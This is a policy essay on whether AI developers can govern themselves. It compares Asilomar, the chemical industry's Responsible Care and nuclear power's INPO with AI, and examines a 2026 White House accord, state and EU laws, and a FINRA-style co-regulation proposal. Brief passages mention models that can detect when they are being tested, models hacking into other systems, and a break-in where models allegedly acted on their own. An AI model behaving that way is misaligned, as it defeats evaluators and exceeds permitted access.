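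The punishment in the game is unrealistic as well. A careful company punishes a careless one by becoming careless itself, which would endanger the public, and many of its own researchers might refuse to do it. Han and colleagues' penalty, slowing the offender down, would be better, but few companies can do that to a rival. Suppliers of computing power perhaps could. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so one competitor may already have some power over another. But if several companies jointly cut off a rival, they would invite another antitrust suit.

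Other differences make restraint easier. The games assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues regard this as a worst case, because the people who run and staff companies also care about avoiding harm. They warn that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so. The games also assume that being first is valuable. In many industries, later entrants do as well as the first or better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, *T* is smaller than executives think, and correcting their beliefs would do some good after all.

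The two-company game leaves out everyone except the two companies. They could keep their truce for years and still run a risk that most people would find intolerable, because the truce only requires each company to be as careful as the other expects.

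## What self-regulation achieved in other fields

Scientists and companies in other fields faced versions of this collective action problem before AI developers did. Molecular biologists limited their own experiments in the 1970s, American nuclear utilities began inspecting each other after an accident in 1979, and American chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct in 1989. The biologists and the utilities had considerable success, and the chemical companies had much less.

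| | Recombinant DNA | Chemical industry | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | Leading molecular biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The companies' trade association | An institute governed by the utilities' chief executives |
| Who checked | Universities' own safety committees | At first each company checked itself; from 2005, outside certifiers | Inspectors from the institute and from other utilities |
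| What happened to violators | They could lose government grants | The association could expel them, but had expelled nobody by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, a report to the regulator |
| What the state did | Made the rules a condition of funding | Collected pollution data and enforced environmental law | Inspected plants itself and could close them |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

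Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974, some of the biologists who had developed the technique feared that altered microbes might be dangerous, and they voluntarily stopped some of their experiments. A committee of the National Research Council called for an international meeting on the risks, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017.

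About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to the 1975 Asilomar conference. They ended the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments and replaced it with four levels of containment, from minimal to high, so that riskier experiments needed stronger precautions. In 1976 the NIH turned these levels into official guidelines, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). The NIH paid for much of the research, so a university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH withdrew some of his funding. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, though many said they would follow them.

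The biologists gave up work they wanted to do, and Alabama Public Radio (2025) reports that their safeguards are still basically in place. It is unclear how much harm the safeguards prevented. No recombinant organism has caused an epidemic, but the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 because the early fears had come to seem exaggerated.

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that many attendees were worried about these weapons, but the organisers feared alarmist reactions and said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered them. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was secretly expanding its weapons programme at the time. The meeting also neglected the wider social and ethical implications of genetic engineering, as the molecular biologist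 Robert Sinsheimer complained that year (quoted by Inf'OGM, 2025).

The public had almost no part in the Asilomar meeting. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt the riskier experiments while a panel of citizens reviewed them. The panel eventually let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which gave them freedom in the short run but led to distrust later. The dispute in Cambridge fits that argument, and its outcome suggests that the biologists could have involved the public earlier without losing the right to do their research.

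About 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and members of indigenous organisations, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told Connecticut Public (2025) that the original meeting had become "this mythical sort of event". The participants wrote 27 "entreaties" rather than attempting a single statement. One condemned biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of attendees, about 30 people.

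Making Science Public contrasts the biologists' promise of 1975 with these requests. The biologists had said what they would not do, so the NIH had something specific to turn into rules. People who sign a request promise nothing and ask someone else to act. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2025 participants were discussing five broad subjects, including AI, and no single promise could have covered them all. But it shows that pledges about one's own conduct have an advantage over petitions such as *Pacing the Frontier*, because a government can adopt a precise pledge almost unchanged.

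### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members to join, as King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

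The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using reports on toxic emissions that the law requires American factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared members with non-members in four steps:

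1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They subtracted that estimate from the plant's actual emissions. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

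Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and to pollute more than others in their branch of the industry. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, a method that can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme worsened its members' performance, but they found no sign of a benefit.

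The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. Only the comparison with non-members shows why an association would have been wrong to take credit for that fall, though it could easily have done so. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

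Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, tried harder to separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% between 1988 and 2001, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

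The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a main estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but a benefit is plausible. An explosion damages a company's own plant and makes headlines, so the company has much more reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions than advice on cutting routine emissions.

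The association responded to its critics by adding outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005. King thought the changes had helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Later studies of certification itself are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

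One likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce pollution without making the plan more ambitious. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when a company sets its own thresholds and pays an auditor to check only whether it followed its procedures.

Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. Overfishing directly hurts the fishermen who agree to limit their catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which it can also protect with public relations.

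### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter ones from the government. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The fullest description of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent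 two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing the report.

INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO recognized only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

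Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades. Their mutual insurer charged highly rated plants less, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. INPO could also afford good inspectors. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million per reactor, and it paid salaries comparable to the industry's.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry's transformation, Rees calls INPO's success surprising. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any one plant could have ruined all the utilities. Rees nevertheless gives much of the credit to the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a passage quoted by King and Lenox.

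The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO's president set out the history in a letter of January 1988, which Austin (1988), an executive at the plant's owner, forwarded to the NRC:

- In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the owner's top executives.
- In December 1985 they gave the plant the lowest grade. The executives were defensive, and the plant kept running.
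- In October 1986 the grade rose slightly, to a 4.
- On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Engineers from General Electric had reported it to the agency after complaining to the owner's managers without success.
- In September 1987 INPO gave the plant the lowest grade again.

The owner's interviews later produced allegations of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep. According to the oil spill commission's report, INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. According to the letter, the engineers and the NRC deserve more of the credit, because the plant had run for 15 months after INPO gave it its worst grade.

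INPO was most effective afterwards. In a letter, it sharply criticised the owner's recovery plan and told the board that reorganising the same managers would not be enough. It asked the owner to send the letter to the insurer and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities began to take INPO more seriously.

American reactors have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the industry has greatly improved its record on radiation. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much. The NRC was active throughout, and every utility belonged to INPO, so economists cannot compare members with non-members as they could for Responsible Care. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO does not publish its grades, so the public cannot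 judge for itself.

### Conditions for success

Five conditions help to explain why the utilities did better than the chemical companies.

**Few members.** Twenty-six chief executives fit in one room and can remember whose plant did badly. The chemical association had about 180 member companies.

In each of the two industries, companies shared a reputation, so a shared reputation is not sufficient for self-regulation to work. It gives companies a reason to set up a scheme, but a company with a bad record can also join to hide behind the others' good name. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this danger along with free riding.

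Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew how to run a reactor and watched operators at work. Certification in the chemical industry had disappointing results, which suggests that checking paperwork is a poor substitute for this kind of inspection.

King puts direct penalties first among the features of effective programmes. They need not be fines; the NIH could withhold grants, and the nuclear insurer could raise premiums.

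Self-regulation can fail without **a credible threat of law**, and the National Commission describes two examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Power companies also relied on a voluntary plan for coal ash when the government held back from regulating it, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

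The recombinant DNA case had weaker inspection than nuclear power, but it had a strong sanction and a government ready to write rules. It also began with a group of scientists who nearly all wanted the same thing. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the nuclear industry had all five at once.

### Which conditions hold in AI

| Condition | Leading AI companies | Universities | Open-weight developers |
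|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | No | Few train large models, but many modify them |
| Shared reputation | Partly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Inspection | Starting | Rare | Possible before release, of little use after it |
| Sanctions | Almost none | Funders can withhold money | Websites can remove a model, but not the copies |
| Credible threat of law | Growing | Mainly through conditions on grants | Varies by country |

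There are fewer leading AI companies than nuclear utilities, and they could easily pay for a body the size of INPO. Their reputations are linked too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, members of Congress proposed rules for the whole industry. But a customer who loses trust in one chatbot can switch to another, so an AI company may gain from a rival's accident as an electricity company could not.

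Inspection has begun with promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Sanctions are the largest gap. No industry body can impose costs on a careless AI company, and California's fines are too small to matter to one. An insurer could fill part of this gap if AI companies had to carry insurance for serious harm and the insurer could see evaluators' findings. The inspecting body should also not lobby. The oil spill commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute for such a role because the institute had long opposed safety regulation.

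Universities are too numerous to watch each other closely, but the NIH guidelines show that this matters less when one funder pays for much of the work. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review already uses funding in this way, withholding grant money until researchers respond to its review. A national funder could do the same on a much larger scale, though not for research that companies pay for.

Open-weight developers are the hardest group to organise. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that generates genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Rice University reports that within a month of publication, a user had added the data back and posted the altered model online. The developers had followed their own norm, but it made little difference. A checkpoint outside the field may work better, such as the one DNA suppliers provide for the protein designers' commitments.

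### How the analogies could mislead

Nuclear utilities had little reason to hide good ideas from each other, because regulation limited competition between them. If an AI company lent staff to inspect a rival, they would see the rival's most valuable secrets. The National Commission and Michael Bromwich, then the federal regulator of offshore drilling, raised a similar worry about copying INPO in the oil industry. The commission added that oil executives would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. Permanent inspectors with no ties to any developer would better protect an AI company's secrets, but they would be expensive and hard to recruit while AI companies pay so much for the same skills.

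Reactors also change slowly. INPO inspects a small number of known designs at fixed sites, and it can measure emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure. AI companies can replace their leading models within months, so an inspection every two years would miss whole generations. AI evaluators also do not agree on what a good result looks like. Outsiders could not easily tell whether an AI scheme was working without something like the legally required emissions reports that King and Lenox used.

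The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had less to lose than AI researchers do now. South Seattle Emerald doubts that anyone could repeat the meeting even in biology, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 led to a boom in biotechnology investment and made researchers more secretive. Many AI researchers own shares in the companies whose work they would have to pause.

Timing also differs, because both industrial schemes followed a disaster that had frightened companies into cooperating. The Hugging Face break-in has had some of that effect on AI companies, but it killed nobody. If they need a disaster like Three Mile Island before they accept real inspection, the precedent is not very reassuring, since the worst AI accidents might be much harder to contain than a partial meltdown.

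The comparison with nuclear power may be too pessimistic in one respect. INPO could not cause a meltdown to see how a plant's staff would cope, so it relied on simulators and on watching ordinary work. AI evaluators can put a copy of the actual model through thousands of dangerous situations before its release, although the results mean less if the model can detect that it is being tested.

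## Whether community norms can replace regulation

Molecular biologists and nuclear utilities regulated themselves with some success, but government agencies could withhold the biologists' grants or close the utilities' plants. Few norms in AI have that kind of government backing, and people who study AI policy disagree about how much the field needs.

### Four positions

Some argue that community norms should be the main way to govern AI development, because researchers know more than officials and law is slow. Ryan Khurana, a former technology policy analyst, took this view after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Khurana thought that journalists had incentives to sensationalise AI and that policymakers were "too technically illiterate to comprehend it", so researchers had to make the ethical decisions themselves. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026 when he told reporters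 that outsiders would struggle to get into the models because they are so complex, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The expertise that qualifies researchers to estimate a risk doesn't entitle them to decide how much of it other people should bear. Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development depends on what most people would tolerate, and most Americans seem dissatisfied. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Khurana also conceded that AI researchers did not normally reject excellent work because of its likely social impact, so the argument relied on a norm that the field had yet to develop.

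A second group expects norms to come first and lead to law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and these practices later became the basis of federal rules. A voluntary trial shows whether a practice is workable before legislators make it compulsory. Without a trial, they may write a law like the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

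Wildeford adds that norms can gain legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, courts often ask what similar companies do, so a common voluntary precaution can become the standard for judging a company that skipped it. This could backfire if companies avoid new precautions for fear of being held to them, or if the whole industry is lax. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, however, an American appeals court held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

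The main objection to waiting for norms to mature is that AI may not allow the decades that aviation had. In 1911 a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a society can learn this way only from disasters it survives. Wildeford raises this objection himself and accepts that governments may have to step in earlier than usual, at the risk of making worse trade-offs.

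Others argue that norms and law need each other. Cibralic, Predd and Girven's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), based on interviews and five tabletop exercises at the research organisation RAND, concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. It argues that companies are closest to where the risks begin, and that large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) adds that letting officials look at a model does not make a company accountable for it. Accountability requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to check the company's conduct against its promises. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

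Combining community norms with regulation can still produce weak rules. If a law only requires companies to follow policies they have written themselves, they have a reason to write policies that are easy to follow. Anthropic's separate, less detailed framework for California suggests that this is a real danger. Legislators can reduce it by specifying what a policy must contain.

The most sceptical position is that voluntary promises delay legislation and mainly serve the companies that make them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, comes close to this view. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote him in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* as saying that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms is through liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Google's record gives sceptics some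 support. After protests over Project Maven in 2018, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition.

Defenders reply that a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to, and that some companies have supported binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill requiring audits before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). A company might endorse one law to head off a stricter one, but outside audits are among the more demanding rules proposed.

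### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is less than 400 words long. The companies agreed to four things:

- internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
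- internal teams with enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of each company's board to examine the reports.

Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

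In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The French lawyer Eric Barbry is less hopeful. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), he asks who will punish companies that don't comply and points out that an audit will not stop an incident. But he also thinks that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing.

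The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
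| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet all five deadlines before any auditor had examined a model. Each company also hires its own auditor. The accord has two of the conditions that helped the nuclear utilities, few members and the beginnings of inspection, but it lacks sanctions.

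Government supervision might make up for some of this if it were independent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The government's main technical experts on AI safety work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The administration has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing," so it has a motive to play down evidence that self-policing isn't working.

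### Did the accord delay legislation?

In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. One came from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, who wanted developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch" (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). The other was Democrat Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Ted Cruz objected to on 29 September, the day of the accord (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

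The accord probably did not cause the deadlock, despite the suspicious timing. The "kill switch" bill had failed to advance more than a week earlier. On the morning of 29 September, before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate negotiations had broken down. Two weeks before that, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation.

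Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, so the blocked bills don't show that most senators opposed them. The accord may still have eased the pressure on Congress afterwards, and Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation. When the current Congress ends in January 2027, unfinished bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

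### The rules that already bind developers

American states and the European Union have not waited for Congress.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
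| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors | – |
| Illinois audit law | Signed in July 2026 | Have third parties audit the safety of AI models | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
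| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities.

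Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to write a framework, report on each model before release and, in most cases, let outsiders evaluate it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in another way that it complies.

California's and the EU's maximum fines differ so much that they amount to different kinds of rule. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and could gain $300 million by cutting a month of safety testing. California's maximum fine for one violation is about $1 million, which would not deter the company even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, which outweighs the gain if the company sees more than a 20% chance of paying it in full. California's law may still deter violations by making them public, but it would then depend on reputation, much as a norm does.

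Older laws apply as well. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a robocall law from 1991. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on California's computer crime law, and the plaintiffs argue that it is no defence that the models acted on their own. In June 2026 the federal government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models because of cybersecurity concerns, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Officials can evidently act fast without an AI statute, but nobody outside the government can easily predict what they will require when there is no statute to read in advance.

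### From norm to law

Many of the practices now in law began as voluntary ones.

| Practice | Voluntary beginnings | Law today | What companies still largely decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic's 2023 policy and the 2024 Seoul commitments | Compulsory in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Where to set the thresholds |
| Documenting a model | Model cards, proposed in 2019 | Compulsory in California and the EU | How much to say beyond the minimum |
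| Attacking one's own model to find dangers | The 2023 White House commitments | Compulsory in the EU for the most capable models | How hard to try |
| Reporting incidents | Promises in 2023 to share information about risks | Compulsory in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 | Whether to report most near misses |
| Outside audits | Evaluations by groups such as METR | Required by the new Illinois law | Elsewhere in America, whether to have one |
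| Screening DNA orders | A group of suppliers in 2009 | A condition of US federal funding | Whether to screen other orders |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Anthropic's 2023 promise, withdrawn in 2026 | No American law requires it; the EU can order a model off the market | When to stop, and for how long |

The table is good evidence for Wildeford's view that norms can prepare the way for law. California's governor signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published its first framework, much faster than the equivalent process in aviation. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any company had a safety framework, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

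American legislators have mostly turned disclosure duties into law, and have done much less to require anyone to stop developing or releasing a model. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this because it largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Disclosure norms seem to become law fairly easily because companies give up little by accepting them and legislators can tell whether someone has complied.

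The accord did little to advance this process. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord's provisions on controls and auditors already appear in draft state and federal rules.

### Capture, rigid statutes and developers who sign nothing

Critics of regulation worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Large AI companies have the money and expertise to influence whoever writes the rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, replies that any system faces this danger, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. A formal process with published drafts would at least let others object. In this respect it seems better than voluntary promises, which companies write without public input.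 But it wouldn't remove the danger, and politicians could capture a regulator too, as the reporting arrangements at the government's AI centre suggest.

Another objection to regulation is that a statute can lock in an error. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that may become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to build capable models with less computing. A company can correct its policy in a week, while a legislature may need a year. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by writing the goal into the statute and leaving the technical details to a body that can revise them. The EU does this by having private standards organisations work out many of the AI Act's technical requirements. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but this helps less because the legislature still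 has to act on the recommendations.

The clearest advantage of law over norms is that law binds developers who have not agreed to it. This matters because the developers who most need restraint may be the least likely to volunteer. Microsoft develops its own models but did not sign the accord, so the accord does not bind it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to Meta.

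Regulation also has gaps. A regulator can fine a company with offices and customers in its territory, but it can do little about an anonymous person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, and it can't easily reach a foreign developer who sells nothing in that territory. On 21 September, more than 20 countries called for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. Most leading developers are based in countries that did not sign, which include the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia.

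### An industry body with legal powers

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes a form of co-regulation intended to combine the industry's knowledge with the force of law. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American securities brokers, who cannot trade without joining it. FINRA writes the rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and can change them.

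An AI version would work like this:

1. Congress creates a supervising agency and requires every company above a certain size to join an industry body. The size could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending, so that small developers stay out.
2. The agency recognises the Frontier Model Forum as that body. The Forum already coordinates risk management among its members, which include every major American developer except xAI.
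3. Each member company gets a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Members' fees pay for staff at market wages.
4. The body writes rules on matters such as testing before release, outside audits and spending on safety. Major rules need public comment and the agency's approval, which should take months. Minor ones, such as an updated test, take effect at once, and the agency can suspend them afterwards.
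5. The body can suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, shut the developer down. The agency has the final say.

If a model scored above the limit on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that released the model anyway could face a suspension and fines enforceable under federal law.

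Compulsory membership addresses the collective action problem, because a careful company would no longer lose out to one that skipped the tests. Congressional approval would also protect the companies from antitrust suits like the one ChatGPT and Claude subscribers filed in September. The nuclear industry's institute had the same kind of expertise but no legal power to close a plant such as Peach Bottom.

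Thomas also explains why legal liability, which Pascal favours, is not enough. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It would therefore take into account only a tenth of the expected harm. Insurance helps up to a point, but private insurers cover American nuclear plants for only $500 million, and the government supports a layer of coverage above that.

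Thomas compares his plan with California's SB 813, which was still a bill when he wrote. In that version, a state commission would license independent verification organisations, and companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary, so a company willing to do without the protection could ignore the scheme. He also thinks companies should have a direct role in writing the standards, because they hold most of the relevant information.

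The largest of the three weaknesses in Thomas's plan is that AI companies could capture the body meant to regulate them. FINRA has thousands of members, but the AI body might have only a dozen, each very powerful. Thomas wants strong independent directors and whistleblower protection to reduce this risk. If all 12 companies had a board seat, an independent majority would require at least 13 more directors who understood frontier AI and did not depend on the industry. Such people might be hard to find.

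The fast track for minor rules is also risky. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. If AI tests could be changed this way, a developer could release open weights under a weakened test before the change was reversed, and nobody could recall them. It would be safer to allow immediate changes only when they make a test stricter.

Finally, Thomas may be too optimistic about the politics. He argues that safety advocates could get enforceable rules in a deal that gives the industry one national standard in place of many state laws. Senators tried something very similar. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That was on 14 September, and the talks had stalled by the end of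 the month. His version might still succeed, but the stalled talks show that the trade is harder to make than he suggests.

### What law cannot reach

Even a well-designed law would leave much of responsible development to researchers, most clearly the choice of what to work on. The EU AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and most people would not want officials approving every doctoral project. Khurana criticized how researchers make this choice, observing that many papers in prestigious AI journals had few uses outside surveillance and that researchers trying to beat a benchmark might not have noticed. A supervisor or colleague can ask how a project might be used in a first meeting, years before any regulator would see a product.

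Regulators also have difficulty making people search thoroughly for problems. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 200 attempts. A tester who makes 10 independent attempts has a 5% chance of seeing this, while one who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance. Both would satisfy a rule that only required testing the model. A regulator could set a minimum number of attempts, but it could not specify the ones that an expert would think of only after trying the obvious ones.

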